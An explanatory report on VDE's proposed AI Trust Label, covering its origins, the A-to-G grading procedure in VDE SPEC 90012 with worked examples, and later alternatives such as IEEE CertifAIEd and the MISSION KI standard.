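# The VDE AI Trust Label: announcement, grading procedure and use by companies

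## What the label is and how it was announced

The AI Trust Label is a proposed label for products that use artificial intelligence. It would show a product's grades, from A (best) to G (worst), for transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. VDE, the German Association for Electrical, Electronic and Information Technologies, drew up the grading rules with Bosch, Siemens, SAP, BASF, the testing company TÜV SÜD and a group of academics. VDE published them on 25 April 2022 in a free document called VDE SPEC 90012.

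VDE was founded in 1893 and writes technical standards, mainly through DKE, the German standards commission for electrical engineering and information technology. It runs DKE jointly with DIN, the national standards institute. VDE also owns a testing and certification company, the VDE Institute (VDE Prüf- und Zertifizierungsinstitut GmbH), which awards VDE's product marks. The association published the rules for the AI Trust Label, and the specification's list of participants includes nobody from the Institute, so VDE's name on the label does not by itself show that the Institute tested the product.

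### Specification, label and certificate

In *Operationalising Trust* (2023), a set of slides for a summer school, Sebastian Hallensleben, then VDE's head of digitalisation and AI, distinguished between standards, labels and certification. A standard describes the metric, a label concisely communicates that a product adheres to the standard, and certification proves that the label is justified. For a refrigerator, these are the rule for measuring its electricity use, the coloured sticker on the door, and a laboratory's finding that the sticker is right. VDE SPEC 90012 corresponds to the measuring rule. A company could in principle use it to grade its own product and print the label without certification. The scheme's entry in the OECD's public catalogue of AI tools, *AI Trust Standard & Label*, allows for both self-declaration and third-party certification.

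Hallensleben described the label as a "short datasheet" attached to a product, with entries such as "Privacy A, Transparency D". He contrasted this with two other ways of handling ethics through standards. One is to write moral rules into the machine, for instance that a car should spare a child before an old person. The other is to regulate only how a company makes decisions, for instance by requiring an ethics board. The datasheet describes the product so that buyers can compare it with others, without prescribing moral rules or company procedures.

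Separate grades show differences between products that a single overall mark would hide. One product may protect personal data well but score poorly on transparency, while a rival does the reverse. The label does not set a minimum acceptable grade. A bank choosing software to process credit applications might reject a D for transparency that a factory would accept. Hallensleben said the acceptable level is a political decision that each jurisdiction makes differently.

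### From the 2020 report to VDE SPEC 90012

The idea came from the AI Ethics Impact Group, which brought together computer scientists, philosophers, engineers and social scientists. According to the University of Tübingen, whose ethics centre took part, the group had been working since October 2019, led by VDE in cooperation with the Bertelsmann Foundation. It was responding to the large number of existing AI ethics guidelines. By 2020 organisations had published well over a hundred sets, nearly all naming similar values, but it remained unclear how a developer should put those values into practice or how an outsider could check whether they had.

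The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) presented the VCIO model, named after its four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. Transparency, for example, is a value. In the later specification, one criterion for transparency is the documentation of data sets. One indicator for that criterion is the question of whether anyone has documented where the data came from, and the observables are the possible answers, from structured datasheets to no documentation.

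The report also proposed an "AI Ethics Label" in the style of the European energy label, with ratings for six values: transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability. These were fairly close to the values in existing sets of principles. In a comparison of 21 such sets that Hallensleben later showed, privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17, and transparency, safety and a group of themes around sustainability and the common good each appeared in 15.

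Under the group's proposal, a system's ratings would not depend on how it is used. Software that estimates whether an offender will reoffend, for example, would carry the same ratings in a parole hearing as in planning for life after prison. A separate risk matrix would sort uses into five classes, from class 0, where no rating is necessary, to class 4, where regulators should permit no AI. A regulator could then require, for example, at least a B on every value for class 2. The group's only suggestion about who should do the grading was an "initial hypothesis" in a footnote that independent assessors would handle levels A to D and manufacturers would declare levels E to G themselves.

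The group acknowledged that its worked examples were not detailed enough for direct use. It asked European standards committees to complete them, and asked the European Commission to prepare legislation giving the framework a status similar to that of the energy label. A smaller body, the consortium that wrote VDE SPEC 90012, completed the examples. Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022) explain in the preface to the specification, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, that such a consortium "does not require the participation of all potential stakeholders". Kosslers (2023), in slides for DKE, describes DKE's committees, by contrast, as open to anyone interested, free of charge. The consortium also issued no public draft, so outsiders had no formal chance to comment before version 1.0 appeared.

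Christoph Peylo of Bosch and Dirk Slama of the Digital Trust Forum initiated the project. Hallensleben led it, Andreas Hauschke of VDE was the author, and Stefanie Hildebrandt, also of VDE, was project manager and co-author. The preface names 17 other experts. Four worked for BASF, three for Siemens, two for SAP and one for TÜV SÜD. The other seven came from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, the universities of Tübingen and Darmstadt, the Steinbeis Institute and the think tank iRights.Lab.

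Seven people whose names are on the 2020 report took part again, which gave some continuity with the earlier work. But the list includes no consumer association or public authority, and the Bertelsmann Foundation is also missing. That is a narrow base for a label that consumers and regulators are supposed to rely on, even if a small group can finish faster than an open committee.

The content also changed, with "justice" becoming "fairness". Environmental sustainability lost its own grade and became one criterion under fairness, next to working conditions in the supply chain. The specification dropped the risk matrix. It describes a product independently of the risk it poses and sets no minimum requirements, though companies, users and governments may set their own.

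### The announcement and the case for a label

It is harder to establish how VDE presented all this in the spring of 2022, because web searches in English and German turn up no VDE press release from that April. The closest source is *Trust in AI*, an article in VDE's own magazine dated 1 July 2022. In it, Strehlitz (2022) reports that VDE published "an initial version of the label" at the end of April, that this version drew plenty of attention, and that the consortium wanted a universally binding, internationally recognised trust label.

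That wording confuses the label with the specification. VDE had published only the specification, which by its own description can "form the basis for attaching a trust label to a product". In September 2023, well over a year later, Kosslers still described it as a template for an internationally valid AI Trust Label.

The backers gave five reasons for wanting one. In Hallensleben's slides, a label:

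- gives a good product "positive differentiation" from its rivals
- keeps competition fair
- helps bring products into line with the values of the company and of society
- makes it easier to comply with regulation
- helps policymakers keep red tape to a minimum

The same list had already appeared in autumn 2022 in Hallensleben's slides, *How standardisation brings AI trustworthiness into practice*. Neither set gives figures for any of the five, so they are best read as the backers' hopes.

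The commercial argument for the label is that companies that have invested in clean data and good documentation have trouble showing this to customers, and a row of letter grades would make it visible. Peylo (2022), speaking for Bosch, stressed that the label should be "easy to understand". Hallensleben also saw a use inside companies, because a development team could read off what it would take to raise a product's fairness rating from E to A. It was uncertain whether buyers would pay for better ratings, but when VDE announced its French partnership in October 2022, Hallensleben predicted that only labelled products would "ultimately succeed in the market", by which he meant the world market.

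In April 2022 the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. The consortium took several definitions from the draft and worked towards compatibility with it, aiming for a description that would demonstrate compliance and also set a product apart from its competitors. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, however, products that meet harmonised European standards are presumed to comply, and a VDE SPEC is not one of those standards. The label's connection to them was indirect. Hallensleben also chaired JTC 21, the joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC that works on AI, and VDE's work was one of the inputs to that committee. A good grade might therefore help a company organise its evidence, but it would not establish that a product complied with the Act. The specification also set no minimum level, so a product could correctly be graded G throughout.

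### The agreement with Confiance.ai

A label known only in Germany would be of limited use to exporters, and within six months VDE had a partner abroad. Confiance.ai was a French research programme on trustworthy AI for critical products and services. It had started in January 2021 with 30 million euros of state money under the leadership of the research institute IRT SystemX, and Airbus, Renault, Thales and Air Liquide were among its 13 founding members. In VDE's *Franco-German alliance develops label for trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI)* (2022), dated 10 October, the two sides announced that they aimed to create a combined label by 2023. (The French news site ActuIA puts the announcement on 6 October.)

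The agreement was a memorandum of cooperation. According to ActuIA, the partners would first combine their earlier work into a common reference framework covering the characteristics a reliable system needs, a way to evaluate them, and key performance indicators. They would then propose a governance structure to promote the label across Europe. Julien Chiaroni, who directed the French government's AI programme, described the label as Franco-German at first and European later.

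Searches found no joint label from 2023 or later. In slides from July 2023, halfway through the target year, Hallensleben described the consolidation of the two sides' work as "ongoing" and the AI Trust Alliance, which was to license the label to member companies, as "under construction".

Confiance.ai ended in September 2024, and its community then set up a European foundation to look after its methods and tools. According to ActuIA, one of the foundation's tasks is to contribute to a European solution for evaluating and labelling AI through the AI Trust Alliance. By July 2025, IRT SystemX (2025) described its own role in the alliance differently, as helping to develop global standards. The French programme's working results include open-source software for finding bias in data sets and for keeping image recognition accurate in bad weather. These tools help engineers build better systems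 but do not grade finished products for buyers.

### The Joint Specification and its successor

A larger group then developed the label idea further. On 21 November 2024, the standards arm of IEEE, the international engineers' organisation, announced a specification written jointly by VDE, IRT SystemX, Positive AI and IEEE (*IEEE Standards Association Announces Joint Specification V1.0*, 2024). It combined VDE SPEC 90012 with the framework of Positive AI, a French business association, and with IEEE CertifAIEd, IEEE's certification programme for AI ethics. IEEE already had a running programme with 167 authorised assessors in 28 countries, and the German project had not built such a programme.

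The Joint Specification keeps the principle of graded results in place of a pass or fail, and applies it to six principles:

- human agency, including people's oversight of the system
- robustness and safety of the technology
- privacy and the governance of data
- transparency
- fairness, together with diversity and non-discrimination
- the well-being of society and the environment

These correspond to six of the seven requirements that the European Commission's expert group on AI set out in 2019. The seventh, accountability, had been one of VDE's five values but no longer had its own heading.

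IEEE SA called the document a "foundation for an AI Trust label" and invited companies to help develop that label, which did not yet exist two and a half years after VDE published its specification. IEEE SA now described the label as a certification programme, whereas Hallensleben's slides had treated the label and certification as separate. One early user of the Joint Specification was MISSION KI, a German initiative that drew on it for its own voluntary quality standard for low-risk AI.

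The partners gave the text to IEEE to develop into a formal standard, as project P8000.1. According to IEEE SA's *IEEE 8000 Working Group* page, the group approved a first draft on 22 April 2026, almost exactly four years after VDE SPEC 90012. The draft restores accountability, bringing the number of scores to seven, and is meant to support a rating service and a certification programme. The current project authorisation, which permits a group to develop a standard, was approved on 4 June 2026, according to IEEE SA's project page, *Standard for a Method and Criteria to Assess the Trustworthiness*. The page lists no finished standard from the group.

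| Quality | 2020 report | VDE SPEC 90012 (2022) | Joint Specification (2024) | P8000.1 draft (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Own grade | Own grade | Own grade | Own score |
| Privacy | Own grade | Own grade | Own grade | Own score |
| Fairness | Own grade, as "justice" | Own grade | Own grade | Own score |
| Reliability | Own grade | Own grade | Own grade, as robustness and safety | Own score, as robustness and safety |
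| Accountability | Own grade | Own grade | No separate grade | Own score |
| Human oversight | No separate grade | Criterion under accountability | Own grade | Own score |
| Environment | Own grade | Criterion under fairness | Own grade, with social well-being | Own score, with societal well-being |

The 2020 report proposed that a product carry the same rating wherever it was used. The IEEE P8000.1 project instead lets assessors select the applicable criteria to suit regional norms, legal systems and cultural values. That may make the standard easier to adopt outside Europe, but two products with the same fairness score may then have been assessed against different criteria, which would undermine the easy comparison the label was meant to provide.

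As of July 2026, VDE's page on trustworthy AI still offered the 2022 specification, VDE SPEC 90012, as a freely available set of metrics, criteria and indicators. The page did not mention an AI Trust Label.

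## How a product is graded, step by step

To grade a product under VDE SPEC 90012, an assessor answers up to 53 questions about it, gives each answer a letter from A to G, and averages the results twice. The product ends up with five letters, one for each value.

### The questions

The questions follow the VCIO model, which goes from values through criteria and indicators to observables. Hauschke and Hildebrandt, quoting the 2020 report, point out that nobody can deduce the lower levels from the higher ones, so choosing them takes "normative decisions" at every stage. For example, the consortium had to decide that live testing deserves a better letter than virtual testing. Most letters are based on a standardised judgement, while the energy label that VDE (2022) took as its model is based on measured electricity use.

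Version 1.0 has five values, 15 criteria and 53 indicators:

| Value | Criteria, with number of indicators | Total | Example of an indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Documentation of data sets (2), documentation of the system's operation (2), intelligibility (4), accessibility (4) | 12 | "Is the data's origin documented?" |
| Accountability | Processes in the life cycle (4), corporate liability (2), human oversight (5) | 11 | "Are the development and training process logged/recorded?" |
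| Privacy | Data processing (1), protection of personal data (3), consent and information (4) | 8 | "Can affected persons review and rectify data concerning them?" |
| Fairness | Fairness during development (7), working and supply chain conditions (2), ecological sustainability (3) | 12 | "Are target groups defined?" |
| Reliability | Reliability by design (8), reliability in operation (2) | 10 | "Is a failure mitigation strategy for the AI-based system in place?" |

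Each indicator has a code. R1.4, for instance, is the fourth indicator under the first criterion for reliability.

### From the product to a letter for each question

The assessor first determines what the product is and what it is for. The grades describe the whole product, including the software and user interface around an AI model. Each product has a single "operational design domain", the environments and situations in which it should work. The assessor judges the product against that entire domain, so a company that defines it narrowly has fewer conditions to test and can answer the later questions more easily.

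The assessor next drops indicators that do not apply. Hauschke and Hildebrandt mark nine as skippable: all five on human oversight, three on privacy, and one on working conditions for outside data labelers. The oversight indicators depend on the human's role. Two apply if a person takes the final decision, two if a person can intervene in every decision, and one if a person only monitors the system and can change it afterwards. For a fully autonomous product, an assessor could skip all five, and the rules do not cover a criterion with no indicators left. A more general clause lets an assessor omit any indicator that does not apply, without requiring a written justification.

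For each remaining indicator, the assessor chooses the observable that fits the product. For the origin of data, an A requires structured datasheets that state who collected the data and how they collected and handled it. A product with no such documentation gets a G. Many indicators use only some of the seven letters. For compliance with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the only possible grades are A and G. Assessors may well disagree about some observables. For example, the letter for defining target groups depends on whether the company has identified "all", "most" or "some" of them.

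When a product contains several models or data sets that would get different letters, the lowest letter counts. For example, if a company has documented four data sets thoroughly but knows nothing about the origin of a fifth, the product gets a G for that indicator.

Suppliers can do part of this work in advance. Under the rules for a "partial label", the maker of a component, such as an image recognition model, may prove the levels for any indicators or criteria that make sense for the component alone. The company that builds the component into a product can adopt those levels "without having to perform a further check". This avoids repeated work, but it works better for some questions than others. For example, a supplier can document the origin of its training data once for all customers, but whether the data suit the finished product depends on the product's domain, which the supplier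 may not know.

### From letters to grades

The assessor then combines the letters within each criterion, starting with the anchor indicators. A negative anchor indicator is a necessary condition, so a G on it gives the whole criterion a G and ends the calculation. A positive anchor indicator is a sufficient condition, so an A on it gives the criterion an A. With any other letter, an anchor counts like an ordinary indicator.

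The tables in Hauschke and Hildebrandt mark only one anchor in version 1.0, a positive anchor in privacy. If a company can justify that its data set contains no personal data, the product gets an A for protection of personal data, even with a G on both other indicators in that criterion. Averaging the three letters would have given an E. The tables mark no negative anchor, although in July 2023 Hallensleben still presented the question about the origin of data as a negative anchor, because it was a prerequisite for two other questions about the data.

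Where no anchor settles the matter, the assessor converts the letters into penalty points:

| Letter | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The assessor adds up the points, divides by the number of indicators used, rounds the result and converts it back into a letter. That letter is the criterion grade. Repeating the calculation with the criterion grades produces the value grade. All criteria count equally here, and no criterion acts as an anchor. (The text says to divide by the number of indicators at this stage too, evidently a slip for criteria.)

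The rounding rule is ambiguous. Rounding to the "next integer" could mean rounding to the nearest whole number or always rounding up, which here means towards a worse letter. The calculation in the text rounds 0.5 to 1, which fits both readings.

The procedure ends with a grade for each of the five values. *Trustworthy AI* (Scher, Kopeinik and colleagues, 2024) compares the scheme to the Nutri-Score food label and describes a combined rating for the entire AI system, but the published rules contain no such step.

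### A reliability grade

Suppose a company wants to grade a camera system that warns forklift drivers when people are nearby. The findings below for this imaginary product follow the observables in the specification.

| Indicator | Finding | Letter | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1.1 Operational design domain | Full description for users, auditors and regulators, but not for all other stakeholders | B | 1 |
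| R1.2 Quality and quantity of data | Documentation of all the required checks, related to the product's purpose and domain | A | 0 |
| R1.3 Quality of development | Justified methods and metrics, but only virtual testing | C | 2 |
| R1.4 Changing environments | No robustness to conditions such as dust or a dirty lens | G | 6 |
| R1.5 Risks | All risks available through a defined interface | B | 1 |
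| R1.6 Security | Measures documented with the product, except those taken during training | B | 1 |
| R1.7 Security updates | Information on the update period comes with the product | A | 0 |
| R1.8 Technical documentation | Yes | A | 0 |
| R2.1 Monitoring | Regular monitoring and testing in key areas | C | 2 |
| R2.2 Failure mitigation | Most of the required measures, but no system restoration | B | 1 |

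The eight design indicators add up to 11 points, an average of 1.375. This rounds to 1, so reliability by design gets a B. The two operation indicators average 1.5, which rounds up to 2, a C. The value grade is then (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5, which also rounds up to 2, so the camera gets a C for reliability.

Always rounding up would change the design grade from B to C, but reliability would still get a C. The rounding method matters more for very good products. A product with a B on one design indicator and an A on the other nine gets an A for reliability if scores are rounded to the nearest whole number. It gets a B if they are always rounded up, because 0.125 becomes 1, and the average of 1 and 0 is then also rounded up to 1.

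### A privacy grade

The first of the three privacy criteria consists of a single question, whether the organisation complies with the GDPR. If it doesn't, that criterion gets a G. If the product earns an A on the other two, its privacy grade is (6 + 0 + 0)/3 = 2, a C. This needs no rounding, so both readings of the rule give the same result.

A company that breaks data protection law can therefore sell a product with a middling privacy grade. Making the GDPR question a negative anchor would not change this, because an anchor affects only its own criterion, and this criterion already has a G.

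### What the averages hide

The camera gets a C for reliability, but a reader can't tell from that grade that it fails completely on changing environments, which could be dangerous in a dusty warehouse. Fixing the fault would not improve the grade. With an A on R1.4, the design indicators would average 5/8 = 0.625, which still rounds to a B, and reliability would stay at C. Improving the monitoring from C to B, however, would lift the camera to a B overall if the assessor rounds to the nearest whole number. A development team that used the grades as targets, as Hallensleben suggested, would therefore have reason to improve the monitoring first and leave the fault alone.

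Making R1.4 a negative anchor would deal with this case, because the design criterion would then get a G and the camera an E for reliability. The rules already allow negative anchors, so a later version would only have to mark the most important indicators as such.

Averaging twice also gives some questions far more weight than others. Each of the two operation indicators makes up a quarter of the reliability score, while each of the eight design indicators makes up a sixteenth. A flat average of all ten would be 1.4, which rounds to a B, but the two-stage method gives a C. (Always rounding up would give a C both ways.) The uneven weights sometimes make the result stricter, as they do here and in the privacy example, where a flat average of the eight indicators would be 0.75, a B.

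The effect is strangest in the fairness score. Checking the data for harmful bias is one of seven questions about development and counts for 1/21 of the score. Monitoring the supply chain counts for 1/6, or for 1/3 if the assessor skips the question about outside data labellers because there were none. A company that neither defined fairness nor checked for bias could get a G on all seven development questions and still earn a C for fairness if it had good supply chain conditions and green data centres.

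When data sets or models differ within one indicator, the specification uses the worst answer. It has no general safeguard of this kind between indicators, even though failures there may be more serious. One argument for averaging is that letting the worst answer decide would give many products a G and make the label useless for comparing them.

### Documentation and performance

On many indicators, a company earns a good grade for documenting something, whatever the result. A product gets an A on R1.7 if it comes with information about the period of security updates, even if that period is a month. The best level on R1.3 requires live testing across the domain and in foreseeable situations beyond it, but no particular result. Hauschke and Hildebrandt define accuracy in their glossary, but none of the ten reliability indicators measures how accurate the product is. The only indicator with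 numerical thresholds concerns the share of renewable energy in data centres. Some other indicators concern the product itself, such as whether it has a fallback mechanism or whether someone could extract personal data from it.

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, criticise this kind of approach in the draft AI Act and the European standards work around it. They do not discuss VDE's label, but their argument applies to it. A model that has learned from data may work on several similar inputs and fail on the next, and neither documentation nor inspection of the training data can rule this out. They therefore ask for three things:

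- a definition of the application domain precise enough to draw random samples from it
- minimum performance requirements based on the risks
- a test on independent random samples that had no influence on the development of the model

The specification partly meets the first demand with its operational design domain. It sets no minimum performance requirement, and its testing question does not mention random samples.

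An outsider can check documentation without rebuilding the product, and the same question works for both a credit-scoring program and a forklift camera, for which no single accuracy threshold would make sense. However, the VCIO model does not require observables to be about documentation. *REBAR* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous systems, uses a similar four-level tree whose observables are numerical data from tests and simulations, such as whether a system detects a specific vehicle.

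### Who sets the minimum

Corrêa, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving*, raise two objections to the VCIO approach. The first is that it is unclear where its values come from and what parameters were used to compare the guidelines behind them. Hallensleben's slides partly address this by listing the 21 documents compared, but they don't include his reasons for choosing them. The second objection is that the method leaves companies to decide how much risk is acceptable. Corrêa and colleagues argue that without an objective measure of risk, the effort to put principles into practice may be pointless.

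The specification leaves buyers and authorities to set thresholds, and even a G is useful information for a buyer who would otherwise have none. This is a fair answer to the complaint that there are no minimum grades, but it does not solve the problem of averaging. A hospital that required at least a C for privacy would still accept the product from the company that breaks the GDPR. To avoid this, the hospital would have to set thresholds for individual criteria or indicators, and the specification does not require companies to publish those results with the label.

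Other German schemes start with the risk an application poses. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue from the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, first determines how much protection an application needs, then analyses its risks and the measures against them. It argues that quality criteria depend heavily on context. For example, software that sorts job applications needs a different assessment from software that inspects car bodies.

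The MISSION KI quality standard of November 2025 draws on both VDE SPEC 90012 and the Fraunhofer catalogue, according to the OECD's *MISSION KI* catalogue entry. It combines their approaches by grading each criterion from A to D and setting a minimum grade that depends on the need for protection. A high need requires an A. Unlike in the privacy example, a good grade on one criterion therefore cannot make up for a failure on another, though a criterion's combined rating may still hide a weak answer.

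### Products that use another company's model

VDE published the specification seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many companies now build products, such as customer service chatbots, on another firm's general-purpose model. Hauschke and Hildebrandt take their definition of AI from the 2021 draft of the AI Act. It covers these chatbots because it includes software that uses machine learning, logic-based or statistical methods to generate content, predictions, recommendations or decisions.

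The questions about data sets are harder to apply. They cover where the data used to develop the AI system came from, who has access to them, whether they contain personal information and whether anyone has checked them for bias. Other indicators concern the logging of the training process and its energy use. The chatbot company may know none of this about the rented model, but it cannot properly skip the questions, because they apply even if it lacks the answers. Since the lowest level counts, the company would still get a G on the origin and characteristics of the data even if it documented its own data perfectly. If it somehow earned an A on the other three transparency criteria, its average would be 6/4 = 1.5, and it would still get a C for transparency.

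The partial label offers a solution if the model's developer is willing to take part. The developer could prove the levels for its training data once, and every customer could adopt them. The chatbot company would still have to show that the data suit its own purpose. None of the 53 indicators covers how often a product generates false statements.

The developer may also replace the model while the chatbot is on sale. According to the OECD entry, an assessment under the MISSION KI standard applies only to the version assessed and lapses after a significant change. VDE SPEC 90012 has no such rule, so the chatbot could keep its five letters after the developer replaces the model it was graded with.

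## Who tests products and which companies have the label

VDE has not named anyone to test products for the AI Trust Label, and web searches found no company that holds it. A company can still grade its own product with the free specification or choose another assessment, such as one of the several that VDE and its partners offer.

### What an applicant would need to know

VDE SPEC 90012 covers the evidence a product needs for the label, through its observables, but not who assesses the product. Hauschke and Hildebrandt name no assessor either. The specification also has no chapter on fees, how long the label lasts or who can withdraw it. In its preface, the project group declines liability, so companies use the grading rules at their own risk.

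The closest thing to an application procedure is a plan that Hallensleben presented in autumn 2022 and Hallensleben's slides from July 2023 repeat. The AI Trust Alliance, which did not yet exist, would have licensed the label in four steps:

1. The company joins the alliance and signs a licence agreement.
2. The company registers the product.
3. The company evaluates the product and declares that it complies with VDE SPEC 90012. For an external audit, an approved certification institution tests the product against the same criteria and issues a certificate.
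4. The company may use the label, and the alliance lists the product in a database.

It is unclear from the slides whether every product would have needed the audit. The slides also give no price, period of validity or grounds for withdrawal. A product had to "pass" before it could carry the label, but the specification has no pass mark, so passing presumably meant that someone had confirmed the grades, even if they were low. The database would have been the most useful part for buyers, who could have used it to check whether a label was genuine.

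### The VDE Institute's certificates

VDE directs companies to the VDE Institute for testing and certification, and to the AI Quality & Testing Hub (AIQ) for AI quality. The Institute publishes a list of its certifications and services under the number PM 045. The edition of 1 May 2026 has 29 entries, mostly for electrical products, components and cables. The list does not include the AI Trust Label or VDE SPEC 90012, and no entry mentions AI.

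Some of the Institute's more general services could still cover an AI product. The table compares these services with the VDE mark, the Institute's safety mark for electrical products.

| Service | What the Institute confirms | Mark on the product | Regular inspections afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDE mark | Full compliance with the relevant safety standards | Yes | Yes, at the factory |
| Special certificate | Particular properties of a product, or a system or process | Yes | No |
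| Confirmation of conformity | That a product, process or service meets specified requirements | No | No |
| Test report | The results of a test, which may follow the client's own conditions | No | No |

The special certificate fits best, because VDE bases it on standards, laws and other technical rules "as far as possible", which seems to leave room for a document like VDE SPEC 90012. This is an inference from the wording of the list, and the Institute does not advertise a test against that document.

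For a special certificate, the Institute tests a sample, reviews the results and decides whether to certify the product. If it does, it permits the client to use the mark and publishes the certificate and the scope of the test on its website under an ID number, so customers can look up what it tested. It does not check the product again, whereas its main safety marks require regular factory inspections even for plugs and cables. An AI product can change with every software update, so a certificate without later checks could soon be out of date.

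A company could also ask for a test report and set the specification's 53 questions as the test conditions. The list does not provide for publishing such reports, and the company may not advertise the product as "VDE geprüft" (VDE-tested) or anything similar. The letters VDE are a registered collective mark of the association, so a company that graded its own product would presumably need permission to print VDE's name next to the grades.

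### Audits by AIQ

VDE now refers companies to AIQ for independent proof that an AI system is trustworthy. VDE and the German state of Hesse founded AIQ in December 2022, eight months after the specification came out, to promote the quality of AI systems and make it verifiable. According to VDE, AIQ evaluates and audits AI systems and issues certificates with a "recognized seal of approval". VDE does not explain who recognises the seal or whether an audit uses the grades from VDE SPEC 90012.

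AIQ's early plans went beyond checking documents. In July 2023, the AI Quality & Testing Hub's *AIQ Hub Vorstellung* (2023) listed four services: developing quality criteria and audits, helping companies follow international regulation, providing tools, and training. It also outlined a test suite for large language models such as GPT-3.5, Claude and Llama 2, based on Stanford University's HELM benchmark. The suite would measure how factually correct and robust the models' answers were, and a public leaderboard would show the results. It would therefore cover false statements, which VDE SPEC 90012 leaves out.

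By July 2026 AIQ had a product called the AI Quality Testing Framework. VDE's *Joachim Bürkle Is the New Managing Director of the AI Quality* (2026) describes it as a way to test AI models of all kinds, in any industry, for trustworthiness and security. The announcement does not give the test method, the price or the form of the result. Bürkle, who came from the IT subsidiary of the railway company Deutsche Bahn, is to establish the framework on the market. VDE also credits AIQ with "projects with various partners" in its first three years, but names none of them.

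### The MISSION KI standard

VDE also offers an assessment under the MISSION KI standard, which is for AI systems below the AI Act's high-risk threshold. In November 2023, the German government's MISSION KI initiative appointed a consortium to develop a voluntary AI quality seal. According to VDE (2023), the members were VDE, AIQ, CertifAI, Fraunhofer IAIS, PwC Germany and TÜV AI.Lab. MISSION KI told the internet industry association eco that it had shown a first version of the standard in October 2024. The partners presented the standard and an online testing portal on 26 November 2025.

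The standard has six quality dimensions, including transparency, non-discrimination and reliability, and divides them into criteria and verifiable measures. VDE's *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026) sets out four steps:

1. Describe the use case, the intended purpose, the handling of data and the limits of the system.
2. Analyse what harm could follow if the system does not work as intended. This determines which requirements matter most.
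3. Assess the system against the quality criteria.
4. Write a report on how far the system meets the requirements and where it could improve.

Companies can carry out the procedure themselves, according to the German press release (VDE, 2025). VDE also offers consultants who hold a kick-off workshop, then work through the analysis and assessment and document the results together with the client. The first 30 minutes of consultation are free, but VDE publishes no price for the rest. This advice is useful to a company new to the subject, but the resulting report is not an independent audit.

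The MISSION KI procedure mainly produces a report on one system in one context, whereas the AI Trust Label would have given buyers five letter grades. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) suggests that companies show the report to investors and customers or submit it with bids for public contracts. The MISSION KI standard replaces the label better for business customers than for consumers, because a procurement office has time to read a report and can ask questions about it, while a shopper comparing two robot lawnmowers probably won't do either.

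### Authors, trials and holders

When VDE announced its agreement with Confiance.ai, it cited the companies taking part, including those behind VDE SPEC 90012, as a sign of industry's "great interest in the label". Taking part does not show that any of these companies graded a product or planned to. A company that doesn't want the label for itself may still have good reasons to help write a specification, such as influencing a future European standard or learning early what regulators are likely to ask for.

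There is little evidence of trials either. Peylo (2022) presented the label on behalf of Bosch in *Digital Trust as new Approach to AI Governance*, six months after the specification came out, but reported no test on a Bosch product. Hallensleben (2023) showed a label for a lawnmower in September with the warning "not actual ratings". Slides from a 2023 conference of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, mention feasibility studies from November 2022 and a use case, so someone may have tried the grading on a real product.

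English-language web searches on 6 December 2026 found no holder of the label, and searches in English and German did not find the names of any AIQ customers. These searches did not cover the two most likely places for a record, the VDE Institute's certificate directory and AIQ's own website. VDE's page on trustworthy AI lists no holder, although an association promoting a label would normally want to publicize the first company to earn it.

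Companies may have used the grading rules without leaving a public record. A company can download the specification, grade a product and keep the result to itself, or it could commission a private test report. Firms with poor grades would have the most reason to keep quiet, so even a thorough search would tend to miss them. But private grades do not serve the label's purpose, which is to inform buyers.

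### A certificate with a named holder

The IEEE CertifAIEd programme, which later contributed to the Joint Specification, does have a named certificate holder in the German-speaking market. In October 2024, TÜV SÜD issued a certificate under the programme to Digicust, an Austrian logistics startup, according to Euro Security's *TÜV SÜD issues certificate for ethically responsible Artificial Intelligence applications to Digicust* (2024). It was TÜV SÜD's first certificate for an ethically responsible AI application.

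IEEE's public record of the certificate lists the company, the product (DEXTER IDP), the version (06.2024) and the assessment report, and confirms that the product met all applicable requirements. Customers can therefore check whether the certificate covers the version on sale.

The public record does not include the separate grades that VDE's label would have shown. The detailed report went to Digicust, and IEEE accepts no liability for the certification. However, IEEE's programme has an assessor, a certificate and a public record, while VDE never named a holder in its published plans for the label.

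TÜV SÜD had helped write VDE SPEC 90012, but it used IEEE's criteria for its first certificate of this kind. It has since introduced its own mark for low-risk AI. According to a separate TÜV SÜD announcement, it also sells voluntary certificates of conformity with the AI Act to manufacturers that want an independent assessment before the mandatory procedure. A company that wants a certificate from a well-known German testing firm therefore has several alternatives to the AI Trust Label.

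### Why no company seems to have the label

The simplest explanation for the lack of label holders is that companies had no way to get the label. The AI Trust Alliance was still under construction in July 2023, and VDE has published no other way to apply. The lack of holders is therefore weak evidence of low demand.

VDE's own experts also seem to have doubted that AI testing was ready. When VDE and Hesse opened AIQ, VDE reported Hallensleben as saying that there were no recognised evaluation criteria for AI quality, no testing tools and "no standards to certify against". In December 2023, 20 months after the specification came out, he said the challenge of testing AI products "has not yet been solved" and complained of a lack of frameworks for describing clear objectives and requirements, although his own project, VDE SPEC 90012, was meant to be one. He may have meant AI testing in general,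 but his remarks suggest that he did not think the specification was enough for certification on its own.

The label's uncertain legal status probably made it less attractive. Peylo expected it to show consumers that a product complied with AI law, but only after "completion and acceptance" by the EU. Hallensleben likewise promised that many labelled products would also conform to the AI Act, but VDE SPEC 90012 is not a harmonised standard. Manufacturers of high-risk AI would therefore have to pay for the legally required work as well as the label.

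Makers of low-risk AI had a different reason to hesitate. According to VDE, the Act imposes only transparency requirements on systems with limited risk, so these companies would have paid for a voluntary label purely to win customers. The MISSION KI standard now serves these companies. Nora Dörr, who managed the project at VDE, said that start-ups and small companies have limited staff and money to bring AI to market. A procedure they can carry out themselves on an online portal suits them better than a paid audit.

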